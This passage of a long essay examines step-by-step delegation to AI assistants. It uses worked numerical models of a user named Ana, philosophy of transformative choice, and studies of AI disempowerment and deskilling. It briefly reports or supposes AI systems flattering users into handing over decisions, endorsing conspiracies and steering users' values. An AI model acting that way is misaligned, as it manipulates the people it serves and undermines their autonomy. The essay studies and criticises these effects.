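| 6 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 70 | 73.5 | −3.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 80 | 96 | −16 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 90 | 121.5 | −31.5 | 25.5 |
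| 10 | 100 | 150 | −50 | 28.5 |

Ana does best if she stops after step 3, when her net value is 16.5. Step 4 lowers it by only half a unit. If step 4 were the last one the company offered, it would hardly matter whether she accepted it, which may be why Barry's choice looks harmless. Each later step lowers her net value by more than the one before, and by step 10 she is 50 units worse off than when she started.

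Now suppose Ana notices every benefit but doesn't notice when a step adds less than 30 units of harm. This is plausible if the benefits come at once, as free evenings do, while the harm is spread thinly over many parts of her life. No step adds more than 28.5 units of harm, so every step looks like a gain of 10. By step 10 she thinks she has gained 100 units, when overall she has lost 50.

Her preferences are also cyclic, and three of the ten steps are enough to show it. She prefers 3 to 2, 4 to 3 and 5 to 4. But when she compares 5 directly with 2, the loss of 31.5 units is large enough for her to notice and outweighs the 30 units of benefit, so she prefers 2.

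How far she goes wrong depends on how small an increase she can notice. If she noticed any increase of 10 or more, she would see that step 4 brings an increase of 10.5 and stop at the best point, just by comparing steps. If she noticed only increases of 20 or more, she would stop at step 7, slightly worse off than at the start. Paying closer attention to each step therefore helps, but may not help enough.

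### Comparing over longer spans

Ana can notice the losses by comparing arrangements that are further apart. Suppose that, like the self-torturer, she can compare two arrangements before committing herself. If she considers three steps at a time, the move from 0 to 3 looks good. Moving from 3 to 6 would add 30 units of benefit but raise the loss from 13.5 to 54. She would notice that increase of 40.5, so she stops at 3.

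A whole-chain comparison, which judges every arrangement against her life before step 1, would still let her go too far. She would accept the arrangement after six steps, because its benefits total 60 units and its drawbacks 54, and would refuse only at step 7. The first three steps gained her 16.5 units and the next three lost her 10.5, but a comparison with the start shows only the net gain of 6. After step 6, a company could honestly tell her that she is better off than she was without the assistant, though she would be better off still if she had stopped at step 3.

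| What Ana compares each new arrangement with | Where she stops | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| The step just before | 10 | −50 |
| The starting point | 6 | 6 |
| The arrangement two steps before, moving two at a time | 4 | 16 |
| The arrangement three steps before, moving three at a time | 3 | 16.5 |
| The arrangement five steps before, moving five at a time | 5 | 12.5 |
| Every earlier arrangement (Carlson's rule) | 4 | 16 |

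Blocks of three do best here partly by luck, because one of them ends at the best stopping point. But any length from two to five steps would have worked fairly well for her. Carlson's rule does nearly as well and doesn't require her to choose a length. It rules out 5 because she prefers 2, even though 5 looks better than 4 and beats the starting point.

Ana will often discover that she has gone too far only after she has done so. Budolfson thinks this is unavoidable, and that the self-torturer should keep advancing until he can tell he is past the best setting, and then stop. How well this works for Ana depends on which earlier arrangements she compares with her current one. If she compares it with all of them, she will notice the problem at step 5, when she is still 12.5 units ahead. If she compares it only with the start, she won't notice until step 7, when she is already behind. Budolfson's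 advice is therefore much safer for someone who keeps a record of several earlier arrangements.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the self-torturer, Ana receives her offers one at a time and tends to judge each against what she already has. In both cases, the benefits are easy to see and the drawbacks are easy to overlook. But not all of the differences between the two cases make Ana safer.

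Steps 9 and 10 are much bigger than one notch on a dial, so she may well notice the problem just by comparing each step with the one before, unless the company splits those two steps into dozens of small permissions.

The self-torturer has more information than Ana, because he can try every setting before he decides, including the worst, while she can't sample the end of her chain. Budolfson doubts that trying the settings would be enough even for him. A brief test of setting 400 doesn't show him what it is like to live with that pain, or how much he would enjoy millions of dollars while he was in it. So Paul's problem arises for him too, and the test alone can't tell him at the start where it would be best to stop.

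Unlike the self-torturer, Ana can often go back. If she reaches step 6 and sees that step 3 was better, she loses only the difference for the time she spent at step 6, plus whatever it takes to undo the steps. But she also has to make the right comparison when going back. If she is at step 10 and considers taking back one task, she would give up 10 units of benefit, which she would notice, and save 28.5 units of cost, which she wouldn't. Every single step back from 10 to 0 looks like a loss for the same reason that every step forward looked like a gain. If she considers taking back two tasks at once, she sees that she would give up 20 units of benefit and save 54 units of cost.

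Later steps may also bring larger benefits than earlier ones. An assistant that knows Ana's calendar, budget and job can do things for her that three separate programs couldn't. Suppose k steps bring a total benefit of 2k², while the total cost is still 1.5k². The net value is then 0.5k², which is only 4.5 after three steps but 50 after ten. Someone who stopped at step 3 for fear of a slippery slope would miss most of that gain. The puzzle shows only that a series of apparent improvements can end badly. Whether Ana's does depends on how her costs and benefits grow, and nobody has measured that for a chain like hers.

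### Setting a limit and keeping to it

Since Ana can't see the curve, she could set a provisional limit before she starts, such as stopping for a year after step 4. At the end of that year, she would compare her life with how it was one step earlier, three steps earlier and at the start, using notes she made at the time. She would need more than one comparison because looking back over a short span can miss costs that build up slowly, and looking back over a long one can miss recent losses that are smaller than the early gains.

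The limit will be partly arbitrary. Elson, in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), says he would accept an occasional ache in his arm for £50,000, but that stopping at £40,000 or £60,000 would also be reasonable. He thinks climate targets are similar. Governments could have agreed on a limit slightly above or below 2°C of warming, and almost any single policy makes a negligible difference to the climate. They should still stick to their target, because if they reconsider it whenever a sacrifice seems pointless, they will reconsider it every time.

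In Ana's example, a slightly arbitrary limit seems to do little harm. If she stops at step 2 or step 4 instead of step 3, she loses at most 2.5 units, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. If she has no limit and goes on to step 10, she ends up 66.5 units below her best possible result.

Knowing when to move the limit is harder. Suppose she has stopped at step 3 when a new model doubles the benefit of every step to 20 units, including the steps she has already taken. If the costs stay the same, the best stopping point is now step 7, with a net value of 66.5, compared with 46.5 at step 3. She would lose 20 units by keeping a limit she set for a worse assistant. White's rule allows for this, since it applies only when people could foresee their circumstances well enough to plan for them. Someone starting with appointment reminders can't plan in detail for features nobody has built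 yet, though she can plan in general terms, for example to keep choosing her own goals.

She can use Portmore's principle to tell good reasons for moving the limit from bad ones. She knew from the start that the next step would save her another hour a week and that she would want the hour, so this is no reason to reconsider. Evidence that the assistant now makes far fewer mistakes is a reason if she didn't expect the improvement when she set the limit. Discovering that she was wrong about how much she would lose by taking a step is also a reason.

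But the company that makes the assistant has an interest in making the old temptation look like new information. If it releases a better model every ten weeks, it can give Ana something new to consider five times a year. Some of the improvements will be real and may justify another step, so she shouldn't ignore them all. She could write down beforehand what would change her mind, and consider improvements only at the yearly review. She should also ask whether an improvement reduces the losses that worried her, because a faster assistant won't restore her practice at managing money. If she has moved the limit by one step at three reviews in a row, each time because the next step looked worthwhile, she is using step comparison again.

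## How each step changes the person who judges the next

When Ana planned to review her limit after a year, she assumed that she would still want roughly the same things. The last ten-step calculation also held her values fixed, and she went wrong in it only because she overlooked her losses. Suppose instead that she notices every loss, but living with the assistant gradually makes her care less about what she is losing.

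### The rationality base

Ana's rationality base would change. This is Ullmann-Margalit's term for the beliefs and desires by which people judge what is rational for them. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"*, a blog post about Ullmann-Margalit's work, gives an example about food. Someone planning the week's groceries weighs prices against her tastes, which stay the same while she plans. But if she spends a lot of time with a friend from another culture and the friend's family, she may pick up their tastes and habits as a side effect, even though she only wanted their company.

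Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three levels at which such a change can happen. The top level contains general principles of rationality, such as choosing the option with the highest expected value. The bottom level contains the probabilities and values that a person assigns. The middle level is how the person arrives at those assignments, including what they notice and what they count as evidence. A big decision changes this middle level. Ullmann-Margalit compares the effect to a gestalt switch, as when someone looking at a drawing of a vase suddenly sees two faces.

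Ullmann-Margalit had abrupt changes in mind, but the middle level can also shift slowly. At step 1, Ana takes an unexpected bill as a sign that she should look at her spending. By the end of step 6, she may take the same bill as a sign that the assistant has forgotten to deal with it. Nobody has argued her out of her old view, and she would probably describe the change as having one less thing to worry about. An emigrant can compare life before and after the move, but Ana has no such clear break, because her standards each month are close to those of the month before.

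### Ten steps with moving values

Suppose again that each of Ana's ten steps brings 10 units of convenience. Step k now costs 2k units of self-direction, meaning how far she decides things for herself and knows her own affairs. If w is the weight she gives to self-direction, she scores step k at

10 − 2k × w

At the start w is 1, so losing one unit of self-direction cancels out gaining one unit of convenience. The ten steps together remove 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 units of self-direction and add 100 units of convenience, so she would score the whole chain at −10 and turn it down.

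Now let the weight fall by 0.06 after each step.

| Step | Weight when she decides | Her score for the step at the time | Score by her starting values | Running total by her starting values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 6.24 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 4.72 | 4 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 3.44 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 2.40 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.60 | −2 | 18 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 1.04 | −4 | 14 |
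| 8 | 0.58 | 0.72 | −6 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.64 | −8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.80 | −10 | −10 |

Ana approves of every step when she takes it. By her starting values she should have stopped after step 4 or 5, but by step 6 she no longer has those values. After step 10 her weight is 0.40, and she scores the whole chain at 100 − 0.40 × 110 = 56. She has made no factual mistakes and has compared each step correctly with the one before.

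A whole-chain comparison helped when her values were fixed, but it doesn't solve the problem here. After only two steps her weight is 0.88, and if she then compared all ten steps with her old life, she would score them at +3.2. Two steps earlier, she would have turned down the same offer. Looking back over a longer span corrects for losses she failed to notice, but she still weighs them by the values she holds when she makes the comparison.

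How far she goes depends on how fast the weight falls. If it fell by 0.05 a step instead of 0.06, she would refuse step 8 and stop at step 7, which scores a respectable 14 by her starting values. But she might not stay there. If the weight kept falling while she lived at step 7, she would accept step 8 as soon as it dropped below 0.625. A few bad mistakes by the assistant might instead make her value self-direction more than she did at the start.

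### Approval and regret

Two different stories fit these numbers. In the first, Ana's father gambled away the rent, and she has checked every bill three times since she was twelve. Living with a reliable assistant slowly teaches her that her money can be in order without her watching it. In the second, she starts with a sensible wish to run her own life, and the assistant weakens it by congratulating her whenever she hands over a decision. In both stories, her weight falls from 1.00 to 0.40, and she approves of every step and regrets nothing.

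So we can't tell from her approval which story is true. We can't tell from the score of −10 either, because in the first story her starting self misjudged how much things mattered.

Her lack of regret is no better as evidence, as Paul's example of contented lobotomy patients showed. Regret doesn't prove that a change was bad either, since someone who joins a severe religious sect may come to regret the happiest years of his life.

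Ana may not be able to settle the matter by asking what she wants to want, because her answer can change along with her preferences. Ullmann-Margalit considered this problem in the case of the man who feared that parenthood would make him boring. *Big Decisions* calls him Old Person before the child and New Person afterwards. Old Person did not want to have New Person's preferences, but New Person was pleased to have them. Ullmann-Margalit was left asking who is answering the question "and on whose behalf".

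Another response, proposed by Pettigrew, is to compromise between the two selves. Ignoring the later self altogether would be odd. In an example from Oxford University Press's blog, someone is offered a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when she is 80. If she loves Disney World now and considered only her present values, she would pay a lot for the pass, though at 80 she may hardly want to go. If Ana gives her first and last selves equal weight, the chain scores 23, halfway between −10 and 56, and she should accept it.

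But suppose the steps had reduced the weight Ana gives to self-direction to zero. Her last self would then score the chain at 100, and the compromise score would rise to 45. The more the assistant erodes her concern for self-direction, the higher the chain scores. Before Ana can average the two selves' scores, she has to decide whether the later self acquired its values in a way that entitles it to a say.

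### Changing on purpose

Many people set out to change their values, most of them gradually. Callard, who described the student of wine, calls this aspiration. Someone who aspires to love classical music can't yet listen to it for the reasons that move people who love it, so she relies on provisional ones. She goes to a concert partly because a friend admires the composer and partly because she suspects she is missing something. She thinks her present taste is inadequate and expects her later taste to correct it. She has reason to trust her later self over her present one, because she is trying to acquire that self's understanding.

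This is the best case for seeing gradual change as benign, and it fits the first story about Ana. If she knows that she checks too much and takes the early steps partly to learn to trust someone else with a bill, a fall in her weight from 1.00 to 0.70 is what she was working towards.

But if Ana only wanted free evenings, she never set out to care less about running her own life. She changed while pursuing something else, so the change doesn't count as aspiration, however gradual it was. Callard explains how a person can reasonably work towards values she lacks, but this doesn't show that the values are good. A recruit to a cult may attend his first meetings in the same spirit as the concert-goer, sensing that the members understand something he doesn't.

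The concert-goer has some protection that the recruit lacks, because she can talk to critics who disagree with each other and decide that her friend's favourite composer is overrated. The recruit hears about the group's values only from the group. Ana would be in the recruit's position if she learned how far to trust the assistant mainly from the assistant.

Someone whose values are changing may also feel torn for a while, and this can help her. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, who has written on whether a radical change of mind can be rational, cites Hili Razinsky's work on ambivalence as a different perspective on that question. An ambivalent person can be drawn to both outlooks at once. When her weight is around 0.70, Ana may still remember why she liked doing her own accounts and already enjoy not having to. That would be a good time to review how she is changing, and by 0.40 it may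 have passed.

### Learning or corruption

Suppose Ana realises at step 7 that she cares less about running her own affairs than she used to. She wants to know whether she has learned something or living with the assistant has corrupted her judgement.

She could first try to explain the change. If she can say that she checked four hundred payments and found one small mistake, she has a reason she would have respected at the start. If she can only say that it no longer bothers her, she should be suspicious. Still, some good changes are hard to explain. Few new parents, for example, can say why they would now give up almost anything for their child.

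Bad changes often come with plenty of explanation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes some conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which users came to believe elaborate conspiracies that the model had endorsed, and told it that everything now made sense. An assistant that writes well can give Ana a persuasive explanation of any change in herself, so she should try to explain the change without its help and check that her explanation mentions something she found out.

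Next, Ana could find out what caused the change and see whether she is still content once she knows. Suppose she learns that the company tried several wordings for its weekly summary and kept the one after which users took back the fewest tasks. If she is no longer content, her contentment depended on not knowing this. If she is still content, she has learned much less. Her new value may be sound despite its unflattering history, just as a woman who loves jazz only because an old boyfriend played it has no reason to stop loving it. But Ana may also stay content because the damage is complete. With a weight of 0.40, she may not care that the company steered her, since being steered is one of the things she has stopped minding.

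Ana could also ask whether the assistant, which has drafted her messages since step 2, itself shaped the change. This is a realistic worry. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which writing assistants built on biased language models shifted both the opinions people expressed and their attitudes afterwards. It adds that even an assistant with no political purpose may push its users in some direction, because it has to choose which arguments and framings to suggest.

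Teachers and friends also change what people value, so influence alone can't be the objection. A good music teacher plays a piece and lets the student hear it for herself, and he gains little if she ends up preferring Brahms. The company that owns Ana's assistant gains whenever she cares less about doing things herself, whether or not anyone designed the assistant to have that effect. She has less reason to worry if she could have reached the same view through people who gain nothing from it. Choosing her own news and companions for two months would give her some idea of whether she would have reached it that way.

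This test also has a gap. Ana may get used to free evenings, as people get used to having a car, without anyone trying to change her. The assistant would have done only its job, but she may still have lost something she was right to care about at the start.

None of these tests is decisive, but a change that passes all three is probably learning. When the tests disagree, who shaped the change should count most, because Ana can partly check that by looking at what the assistant showed her and who profited. The other two tests depend more on her own judgement, which is in doubt.

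### Experiments on slipping standards

Psychologists have tested whether people accept a gradual decline more readily than a sudden one, mostly by studying dishonesty. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed people photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but first had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. Approvals had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was outside that range.

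For half of the 76 participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by roughly 40 cents a round to the same level. Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the other group approved 24%. In a second study, 74 people went through twelve such rounds, then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen a gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23.

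This result has not held up, although it looks like a small-scale example of step comparison. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one representative study, which failed to confirm it. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he had never had the raw data. These numbers are therefore not sound evidence for an argument about AI.

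Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one by Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students solved maths problems for money. Some earned $2.50 per correct answer throughout, some earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and some started at 25 cents and earned more each round. Students whose reward rose gradually cheated at about double the rate. But in four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they got the chance straight away than when they had first engaged in minor corruption.

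Even if all these studies had agreed, they would provide little evidence about whether people's values change. Someone who approves a $14 estimate may have come to believe that the jar holds more than it does, or may think that nobody will check, without caring any less about honesty than she did an hour before. In Ana's example, by contrast, the facts are never in dispute, and only the weight given to them changes.

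### What Claude's users liked

Real conversations with AI give a better idea of what people approve of. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they might disempower the user in one of three ways. Claude might distort the user's beliefs about reality, she might hand her value judgements over to it, or she might let it decide on actions that ought to express her values. In some conversations about relationships, Claude called a partner toxic or manipulative and told the user to leave. Users often accepted its judgement without reasoning about it themselves.

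Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But the rate depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% in software development. So a record of delegating code is poor evidence about delegating the sort of decision Ana hands over at step 7.

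The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. When there were signs that disempowerment had actually happened, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had made value judgements or taken actions that were not really their own.

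The low ratings are only limited evidence that people object when an AI system overrides their values. The researchers identified many of these cases by signs of regret, such as a user writing that a message she had sent "wasn't me", and people who say they regret something tend to rate it badly. A user who had come to share Claude's values wholeheartedly, as Ana had by step 10, would have expressed no regret and given a thumbs-up. The researchers detected no case of distorted value judgement in the main sample, but they caution that there may have been some.

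They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person's values from month to month. Cases with at least moderate potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the sort of people who leave ratings may have changed too. A high rating for being told what to do isn't always a bad sign, because someone in a crisis may reasonably want to defer for a while.

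### Following the same people for longer

To find out whether people's values shift as they delegate, researchers would have to follow the same people over months or years. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up with 114 adults from an earlier experiment. In the summer of 2024, some of them had talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the rest had used AI as usual. After five weeks, neither group had become measurably more dependent on AI, so the researchers surveyed them again a year later. Five weeks may be too short to detect a slow change, and so may the one-month trials that Ana relies on.

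The study's main finding was that people with stronger motives for using AI in 2024 reported more problematic use a year later, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of their lives. The link ran mostly through their use of AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties, even for people whose motives had been practical, such as learning or finding information. Suh and colleagues suggest that problematic use depends on whether people drift towards using AI for emotional purposes. Such a drift would change what people want from AI, but that falls short of changing what they want from life. All 114 participants volunteered for the follow-up, and the researchers assigned nobody to go without AI. They measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't show how much it had grown.

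*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised study in which participants who spent more time with a chatbot each day became more emotionally dependent on it and saw less of other people. The study has a similar limitation, because it had no group without a chatbot and lonelier people may simply have talked to the chatbot for longer.

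*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) comes closer to measuring standards. It surveyed people in three waves about whether various uses of AI counted as cheating. Their views shifted most on using AI for academic theses, but the waves had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so a few people could account for much of the shift.

Others have pointed out the same gap. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that long-term studies have tracked whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they keep their ability to reason independently. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much they would delegate in imagined situations, and says longitudinal studies would be needed to find out whether they keep to the same limits after delegation has gone well. So nobody knows whether a figure like 0.06 a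 step is realistic.

### Notes from the starting self

Ana already keeps notes on what she hopes to gain from each step. To protect herself against changing values, she would also need to record what she cares about and why. She could express her weights as trades. Before step 1, she might write that she would want ten free hours a week to let somebody else choose where she lives. If after step 10 she would settle for four hours, the weight she gives to making that choice herself has fallen to 0.40.

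Her reasons will be more useful to her later than her verdicts. If she writes only that she never wants a machine to handle her money, she will have nothing to examine later except a feeling she no longer has. If she writes that her father gambled away the rent and nobody noticed until it was gone, she can ask at step 6 whether she would notice now. She may find that she would, because the bank alerts her to any large payment, and then her old worry has been addressed. Otherwise, she has stopped worrying even though the risk remains.

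Ana would get another clue by asking herself the same questions after every step. Learning tends to be uneven because it depends on what happens. Her trust might jump after the assistant catches a fraudulent charge and drop after it books the wrong flight. If her weight instead falls by the same 0.06 every time, through good months and bad, she is probably just getting used to things. This is only a clue, since steady good service could also produce steady learning.

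But the later Ana has to read the notes, and at 0.40 she may find them touching and slightly neurotic. She may be right, and her starting self shouldn't have a veto over someone who knows more than she did. Ana could still agree at the outset to wait six months and talk to somebody else before taking any step on which her old and new weights give different answers. In the example, the answers would first differ at step 6. She should keep the notes on paper, because if the assistant summarises them for her, it controls the evidence she uses to check its influence.

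### People who did not take the steps

A friend who has never used an assistant hasn't changed as Ana has, and may still judge as she once did. A reviewer with a weight of 1 would object at step 6 and score the finished chain at −10. Outsiders do notice such changes. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand dependence on AI, bystanders described people who treated chatbots as the solution to everything and told others to just ask ChatGPT.

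But these bystanders were describing behaviour, and Ana behaves the same way in the story about her father as in the one about the flattering assistant. A friend who dislikes AI will disapprove in either case. The friend also lacks the experience that might justify the change, much as people without children are poor judges of whether a new parent has lost their sense of proportion. Someone who took several of the steps and then gave them up would be better placed to judge, because she knows what the free evenings are like, though she may be unusual for having turned back.

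Ana should choose her reviewers before step 7. Once the assistant selects which contacts she keeps up with, she could lose touch with the people most likely to object, even without a quarrel. She should show the reviewers her original reasons along with a description of an ordinary week, so they can judge whether the change addresses the concerns she started with. Otherwise they will tend to ask whether they would want to live like that themselves.

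Suppose Ana has reached step 8, and her notes and her oldest friend both suggest she should have stopped at step 5. The decision is hers, but she can tell her friend what she has learned since step 5. If she describes two years of accounts that she checked herself, her friend may well change their mind. If she can only say that the later steps no longer bother her, she would do well to go back to step 5 for a few months and see whether they start to bother her again.

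## Why a chain of reversible steps may not be reversible

Going back to step 5 for a few months is good advice only if Ana can still do it. She chose small steps partly because she could undo each one easily. At step 8 she can still switch the assistant off, but that doesn't bring back her knowledge of her own accounts or the free hours in which she used to keep them.

### Four meanings of "reversible"

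Somebody who calls Ana's steps reversible could mean any of four things:

1. She can undo a step now.
2. She will still be able to undo it later.
3. She can undo all the steps together.
4. Someone will still want to undo them.

A step that is easy to reverse when it is taken may be harder to reverse later. On the day Ana hands her budget over to an AI, she can take it back in ten minutes, because she was managing it herself the week before. Two years later she is out of practice. She can probably still take the budget back, but she might need two months and have to pay a few late fees.

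Suppose instead that every step stays easy to undo by itself. Ana could find the two hours a week needed to do any one task herself again, but all ten would take twenty. She had those hours before step 1, but she has since accepted a job with longer days because the assistant was looking after everything else. The order in which she takes the tasks back matters too. Before she can negotiate her own salary again, she has to get back in touch with friends who can tell her what other people earn.

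Even if she could undo everything in an afternoon, she might not want to, because her values may have changed along the way. In an institution, the people who would want to go back may have retired, and their successors may never have seen the old arrangement work.

A decision can therefore become irrevocable long after someone makes it. Ullmann-Margalit compares opting to setting out on a road that becomes one-way "as from a certain point". Ana could pass that point between two steps, just by living with the assistant for another year.

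### Ten steps at 95% each

Suppose each of Ana's ten steps has a 95% chance of still being reversible in five years, and that the steps are independent of each other. The chance that all ten are still reversible is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So there is a 40% chance that she can no longer undo at least one of the steps, although each looked safe when she took it.

Independence is unrealistic, because the steps have causes in common. All ten run through one company's app, and one person has to remember how to do all ten tasks. If the steps tend to stay open together or close together, the chance that all of them stay open rises above 60%, and it reaches 95% if they always do. But Ana's chance of losing every way back at once also rises, from about one in ten trillion if the steps are independent to 5% in that case.

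The chance that all ten steps stay reversible could also fall, because Ana has limited time for practice and keeping up one skill may mean neglecting another. In the extreme case, where no two steps ever both become irreversible, the chance is 50%.

Those limits assume that each step in the chain has a 95% chance of being reversible. If Ana estimated that figure for a step taken alone, it is probably too high here, because later steps often build on earlier ones. Suppose each of the other nine steps lowers a step's chance by one percentage point, for a total drop from 95% to 86%.

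| How the steps are related | Chance that all ten stay reversible |
|---|---|
| Independent, 95% each | 60% |
| All stay open or all close | 95% |
| No two ever close together | 50% |
| Independent, but only 86% each | 22% |

The last row probably shows the most realistic direction for Ana, though the numbers are invented. All four rows leave out whether she could find the time to undo the steps together and whether she would want to.

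### What closes the way back

In private life, a series of reversible steps can become hard to undo through stepwise commitment, an idea Ullmann-Margalit takes from Janis and Mann. Someone might take a summer job at her uncle's firm, then a permanent one because she knows the work. She rents a flat nearby and passes an exam that only this industry recognises. She could have left at any time, but each move made leaving harder, and she never decided on the career.

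In this example, the commitment comes mostly from what Ana builds around each step. After step 4, her colleagues' assistants book meetings directly with hers. After step 6, she rents a better flat because the budget shows that she can afford it as long as something keeps track of every euro. After step 8, she has a job in which people expect a reply within the hour. She didn't agree to any of this when she accepted the steps, and switching off the assistant wouldn't undo it.

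Institutions also lose people and records. Suppose a city housing office lets an AI system decide applications. The office moves its ten caseworkers to other departments, then cancels their training course, then stops keeping files in a form people can follow. Landlords come to expect same-day answers. The office could have reversed any one of these changes within a month, but a new director who wanted caseworkers back would have to reverse them all while applicants waited.

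These losses reinforce each other. As a skill fades, going back looks harder, so there seems to be less reason to do it, and the skill fades further.

### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, which doctors then used on some days and not on others. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

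The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed, and it isn't clear that chance alone decided who was examined without AI in the later period. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the rate. But the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect the rate. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per examination stayed the same.

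In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a reversal. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

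| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after giving up the AI than before getting it. This is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and one of them did only 14 examinations in the last phase.

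Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once doctors stop using AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors, also not randomised. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided work, and the others showed no significant change. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concludes that nobody has yet established how large or lasting such losses are.

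People can sometimes regain a skill they have lost. Someone who hasn't spoken French for ten years may stumble on her first day in Paris and manage well by the end of the month. So a drop in unaided performance doesn't show that a person can't go back, only that she would do worse for a while. How much that matters depends on how long recovery takes and what goes wrong in the meantime. Ana would pay a few late fees, but a doctor who is out of practice for a month may miss an adenoma.

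### People who never had the skill

Ana kept her own accounts for years before step 6. Someone who gets an assistant at eighteen may never learn how, and so would have no skill to go back to. Experiments on learning with AI are therefore also relevant, and several randomly assigned who had access to AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill someone most needs to supervise an AI that writes code.

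Some of the assisted programmers learned a lot. Those who asked only about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more, while those who had the AI write everything averaged under 40%. Four people began with a question or two and had handed over all the coding by the second task, a small version of Ana's chain in 35 minutes. They also scored poorly, mostly because they hadn't learned the second task's concepts. Each of these groups had only two to seven members. Because people chose their own way of working, the better learners may just have been more curious.

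*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with school arithmetic. In the second experiment, people solved fraction problems with AI until the researchers removed it without warning. They then solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. Those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The people who had asked for answers also skipped more problems than those who had worked without AI. If that carries over to ordinary life, it affects the wish to go back to working without AI as well as the ability, because the first weeks of doing one's own accounts again take patience. But the researchers tested people only minutes after removing the AI, and paid nothing extra for right answers.

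The effect can last at least two days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. The AI users did better on the tasks but scored 41% on a quiz straight afterwards, against 53% for the other group, and 39% against 52% two days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues, with about 1,000 secondary-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised performance in maths practice by 48% and lowered unaided exam results by 17%.

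AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test that day, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of them used it to explain things. The few who had it do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that steered some learners towards using the same AI as a tutor, for example by withholding answers. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests.

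So an assistant that explains Ana's budget to her might make her better at budgeting. But in her chain, she still corrects every draft at step 2, and from step 3 the assistant increasingly does the work without her. People learned least from that kind of use.

### Organisations that went back

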